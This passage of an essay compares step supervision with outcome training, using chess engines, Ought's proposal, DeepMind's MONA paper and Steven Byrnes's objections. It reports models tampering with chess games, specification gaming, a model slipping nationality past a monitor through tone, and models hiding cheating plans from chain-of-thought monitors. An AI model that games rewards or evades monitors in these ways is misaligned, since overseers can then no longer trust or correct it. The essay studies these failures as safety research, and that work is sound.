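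Their first reason for building such systems is that some tasks, such as predicting a vaccine's long-term effects, advising governments, and AI safety research, have no outcome that can be measured in time to learn from. Other tasks have quick outcomes, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. AI trained only on outcomes will improve fastest at the tasks with quick outcomes, which are not the ones where people most need help.

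The other reason is that an AI system can game a measured outcome. Measures such as profit or user ratings only partly distinguish good results from results that merely look good. As systems become more capable, they find more ways to raise the measure, some of which could be catastrophic, such as tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

For example, developers could train an AI business adviser on the returns that followed its past decisions, or train it to make decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges to be good before the results are known. Ought also describes a compromise in which the system imitates the decisions people would make in advance and uses predicted returns only to choose between options that look equally good.

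Ought's example of outcome training is MuZero, the game-playing successor to AlphaZero. MuZero has three networks. The first turns the board into an internal state, the second predicts how a move changes that state, and the third predicts the result and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to predict rewards, so nothing ensures that the internal state matches anything a player would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game that a person could inspect.

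Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that their preferred approach, supervising steps, had been losing. They called the history of machine learning "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", after Sutton's essay. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system at once to improve the final result, had replaced more structured designs, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive. They hoped that one part of a step-supervised system could protect it by reviewing every proposed change and rejecting any that improved results but left another part without a clear role.

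A commenter named Ivan asked why anyone would install such a reviewer when facing "strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". He thought modular systems were more likely to survive because they are cheap. A company building a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network for less than it would cost to train one network for the whole job.

Another commenter doubted that step-supervised systems are easier to make safe. Someone who knows what outcome a system was optimised for and in what environment may predict its failures better than someone reading thousands of lines of human-written code. Stockfish's classical evaluation gives this some support, because even programmers who knew the code could disagree about where part of a score came from.

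### The argument from chess

Stockfish's history supports Ivan's view. Its evaluation was once close to what Ought recommends, because it consisted of parts whose roles a chess player could explain. Developers judged changes mainly by test games, and no rule required terms to keep their meaning. The readable parts eventually disappeared, although nobody set out to make the evaluation unreadable.

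Human judges also fell behind the engines, and grandmasters had to study AlphaZero's ideas before they could use them. A critic of Ought can conclude that a developer who insists on human approval for each step will build a weaker system than a rival who trains on results, and that customers will prefer the rival's system. Step supervision would then do little for safety even if it worked, because few people would use it.

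This is a serious argument, but it assumes that results in other fields are as good a guide as results in chess.

### How far do chess results resemble other results?

Chess results are exact, cheap and frequent, and a program that wins within the rules harms nobody. Other tasks share some of these properties.

| | Chess | Ten-year forecasts | Policy advice | Long research projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
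| **Exact** | Yes | Yes, if the question is well worded | No | Sometimes |
| **Cheap** | Yes | Yes, apart from the wait | No | Rarely |
| **Frequent** | About a billion test games a year for Stockfish | One result per question, after ten years | A few per decade | One per project, after months or years |
| **Harmless to pursue** | Yes, within the rules | Mostly, unless the forecaster can influence the event | No | Depends on the subject |

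Forecasting falls short of chess mainly because its outcomes arrive too infrequently. Suppose a developer wants to check whether a change to a forecasting system raises its share of correct yes-or-no answers from 70 to 72 percent. A standard test needs about 4,000 questions. Stockfish's volunteers run that many games in about two minutes, but if the questions concern the next decade, the developer has to wait ten years to evaluate a single change. The developer could train the system on questions about next month instead, but skill at those may not carry over to longer-range questions.

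Policy advice meets none of the four conditions. Fishtest can play two versions of Stockfish from the same opening, but a country can't adopt two policies at once, so nobody sees what the rejected one would have done. Bad advice also causes harm before anyone can learn from it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun listed theoretical research among the tasks without available outcomes. That is now less true of mathematics, because a program such as Lean can check a finished proof. It is still true of research whose value depends on whether other scientists can build on it years later.

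An exact measure of success matters most when a system does something that nobody understands. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. *MONA*, a paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that this move, known as Move 37, deserved trust because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. If a measure has flaws, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or may only be exploiting a flaw.

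Suppose training tries 1,000 strange strategies, only one of which is good, and the measure wrongly gives the top score to 1 percent of the others. About ten bad strategies then get the same score as the good one, so more training doesn't help separate them. In Go, the measure has no such errors, so training can safely keep whatever wins.

Even in chess, winning is a safe goal only for a program that can only play legal moves. Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game, which AlphaZero had no way to do.

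Models behave this way outside chess too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies for specification gaming (meeting the literal goal in a way the designer didn't intend). Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, and so did letting the models reason for longer. In most test environments at least one model rarely cheated, so the behaviour isn't inevitable, but the trend is in the direction Ought feared.

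### Rewarding approval instead of results

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is the most developed attempt to keep a system from learning strategies its overseers can't follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + approval

The overseer approves an action based on how useful it looks for the rest of the task, so the system can still learn to plan ahead. However, the overseer judges the action without seeing what it leads to, and earlier steps never get credit for later rewards. An action that sets up a later trick gets no extra reward unless the trick already looks good to the overseer.

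Scoring each step is therefore not enough. If a developer adds step scores but still trains on the total reward, the system learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, even if they achieve that score by cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Another model penalised any rewrite that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

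With ordinary training, the model's decisions became almost perfect, which should have been impossible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, and its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewrite praised her very low debt-to-income ratio when the application called her Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English".

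The following table shows why MONA removes the incentive, if a correct decision earns 1 point.

| Rewrite | Penalty | Average reward for the later decision | What ordinary training credits to the rewrite | What MONA credits to the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Slanted by nationality | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under MONA, the slanted rewrite has no advantage. The model trained with MONA decided correctly about 70 percent of the time, the best it could do without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

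In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get information past a monitor, but not that training with the monitor caused it to do so.

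The researchers also tried basing approval on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the rewrite earned approval if that decision was correct. The slanted rewrites came back. Math-Shepherd's and Lc0's scores also come from results. MONA has to exclude such scores, although they made learned evaluation so strong in chess.

The chess finding that bears most directly on the safety case is that human judgement limited engines mainly where nothing else could correct it. In Ng, Harada and Russell's form of reward shaping, a bad human estimate does no harm because later results cancel it. MONA deliberately removes that correction, because a system could learn to game the same results that would correct an overseer's mistake.

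### What does approval cost?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA gives up some strength. They write that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA because people did not see the move's value in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

A system trained on approval can still surpass its overseer, because the overseer may recognise a good action without being able to think of it, as Alex did in the deception experiment. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee. A program that always chooses the move from which a particular chess master would go on to score best will do at least as well as that master. The proof assumes that approval reflects how well the master would actually do, rather than how well the master expects to do.

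The chess models that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores are the closest thing to a measurement of how strong a player approval alone can produce. The largest played at grandmaster level without learning from the results of its own games, though it stayed weaker than Stockfish. Training on approval alone can therefore produce a very strong player when the overseer is even stronger. But the safety case concerns overseers that are weaker than the systems they supervise.

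When Farquhar and his co-authors presented MONA online, a commenter asked why companies weren't already using it if it worked. Rohin Shah, one of the co-authors, declined to speculate about companies but said there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers probably didn't need it. The 2026 findings on specification gaming make that answer less reassuring. But MONA only addresses gaming that involves plans over several steps, and the findings don't show how much of the gaming was of that kind.

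### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had criticised essentially the same idea in 2023, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He was responding to a version that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had explained to him. In that version, an AI system thinks in isolation and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. An auditor sometimes rates the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the proposal.

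Byrnes agreed that supervising steps prevents one kind of disaster, in which a system gains a little power by accident, scores better as a result, and learns to seek more. His main objection was that it would make systems less capable. He expected systems powerful enough to be dangerous to lose a very large part of their capability, perhaps all of it. He allowed that the systems of 2023 might lose none or even become more capable, which fits the gain that OpenAI reported from step supervision in mathematics that year.

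He compared such a system to an employee who writes each email believing that the world will end when it is sent and that only the boss's opinion of it will matter. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. That may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't know. The system has no reason to prefer that question except the auditor's approval, so the auditor would have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals. If one proposal in a thousand is good, an auditor who wrongly approves 1 percent of the bad ones will approve about ten of them, which is the same problem that a flawed measure of results has.

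Chess is a misleadingly easy case for an auditor, because the legal moves form a short list and the board shows everything that matters. In an aeroplane project, the auditor has no list of possible steps, and much of what matters is in the designer's head.

Byrnes also expected trouble with steps that gather information. A system might say it is unsure about a laser safety rule and propose buying the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the system really is unsure, so training rewards questions that look useful to the auditor instead of those that would resolve the system's uncertainty.

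Shah gave a partial answer when a commenter raised a similar worry about MONA. Suppose the task is to book a table, and the overseer wrongly approves a click on the restaurant's menu. The overseer sees that history at the next step and can approve going back, so the system wastes some clicks but remains useful. This works when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm, which is truer of booking a table than of choosing bolts. For harder cases, Farquhar and colleagues suggest putting far more resources into approval, for example by commissioning a research team to study a proposed action. Byrnes had already considered very thorough audits and thought they would reduce the drawback but not remove it.

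His other objection was that the system might acquire goals of its own. During its unobserved thinking it would learn to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors, and it might come to care about events beyond the next audit. Good scores in training would not reveal this. Karnofsky replied that such a failure seemed noticeably less likely than one caused by rewarding harmful results. MONA likewise says that its method removes an incentive but guarantees nothing. Byrnes warned that his view depended on his expectations about future AI, which he thought might not hold for language models. Chess does little to settle this disagreement, because an engine's goal of winning never has to apply outside chess.

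### When the visible reasoning earns the reward

Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision lets a system think unobserved for hours between proposals. Byrnes called the name "process-based" almost a shell game because each proposal is itself the outcome of a process nobody has seen. Developers could also supervise the written reasoning, but that would reward a model for writing whatever its supervisors like to read.

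Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat can teach it to hide the plans and keep cheating. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive.

Kim and colleagues' chess models became more accurate when training rewarded their analysis, but Stockfish could check every claim in it. Safety depends on claims about why a model acted, which Stockfish can't check. For example, it can confirm that a capture wins a rook, but not that the model chose the capture for that reason.

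Supervisors may also have less reasoning to read in future. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor a model's reasoning are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers expect this trend to continue as models improve, partly because better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

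### What each side can take from chess

Critics of step supervision can fairly say that developers don't keep readable parts on merit alone. Anyone who wants an AI system to stay readable will have to require it, for example by law or contract, and accept the drawbacks. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves suggested that future laws on algorithmic transparency might help.

The critics can also say that requiring human approval does more harm as the system gets stronger. In 1980, a rule that rejected moves people didn't understand would have hurt an engine's play very little, because most of its strange moves were mistakes. The same rule would now block some of a modern engine's best moves.

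The safety of outcome-trained chess engines isn't fair evidence about the safety of other systems. Stockfish has never altered a scoresheet to win, but it has never had the means to, so its record doesn't show how a system with those means would behave.

Supporters of step supervision can point out that Linscott's group had to play chess games to find out that a better score on their training measure, a substitute for game results, didn't mean a stronger network. A company training a policy adviser on next year's unemployment figures would have no comparable way to check whether its measure favoured good advice.

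Stockfish still scores steps, but those scores now come largely from Lc0's games, so supporters of supervising steps can't claim this as a success for human oversight. The weakness of substitute measures also doesn't show that human approval would be better. Even a flawed measure can be useful, as material was for the students at Linköping, who had little computing power.
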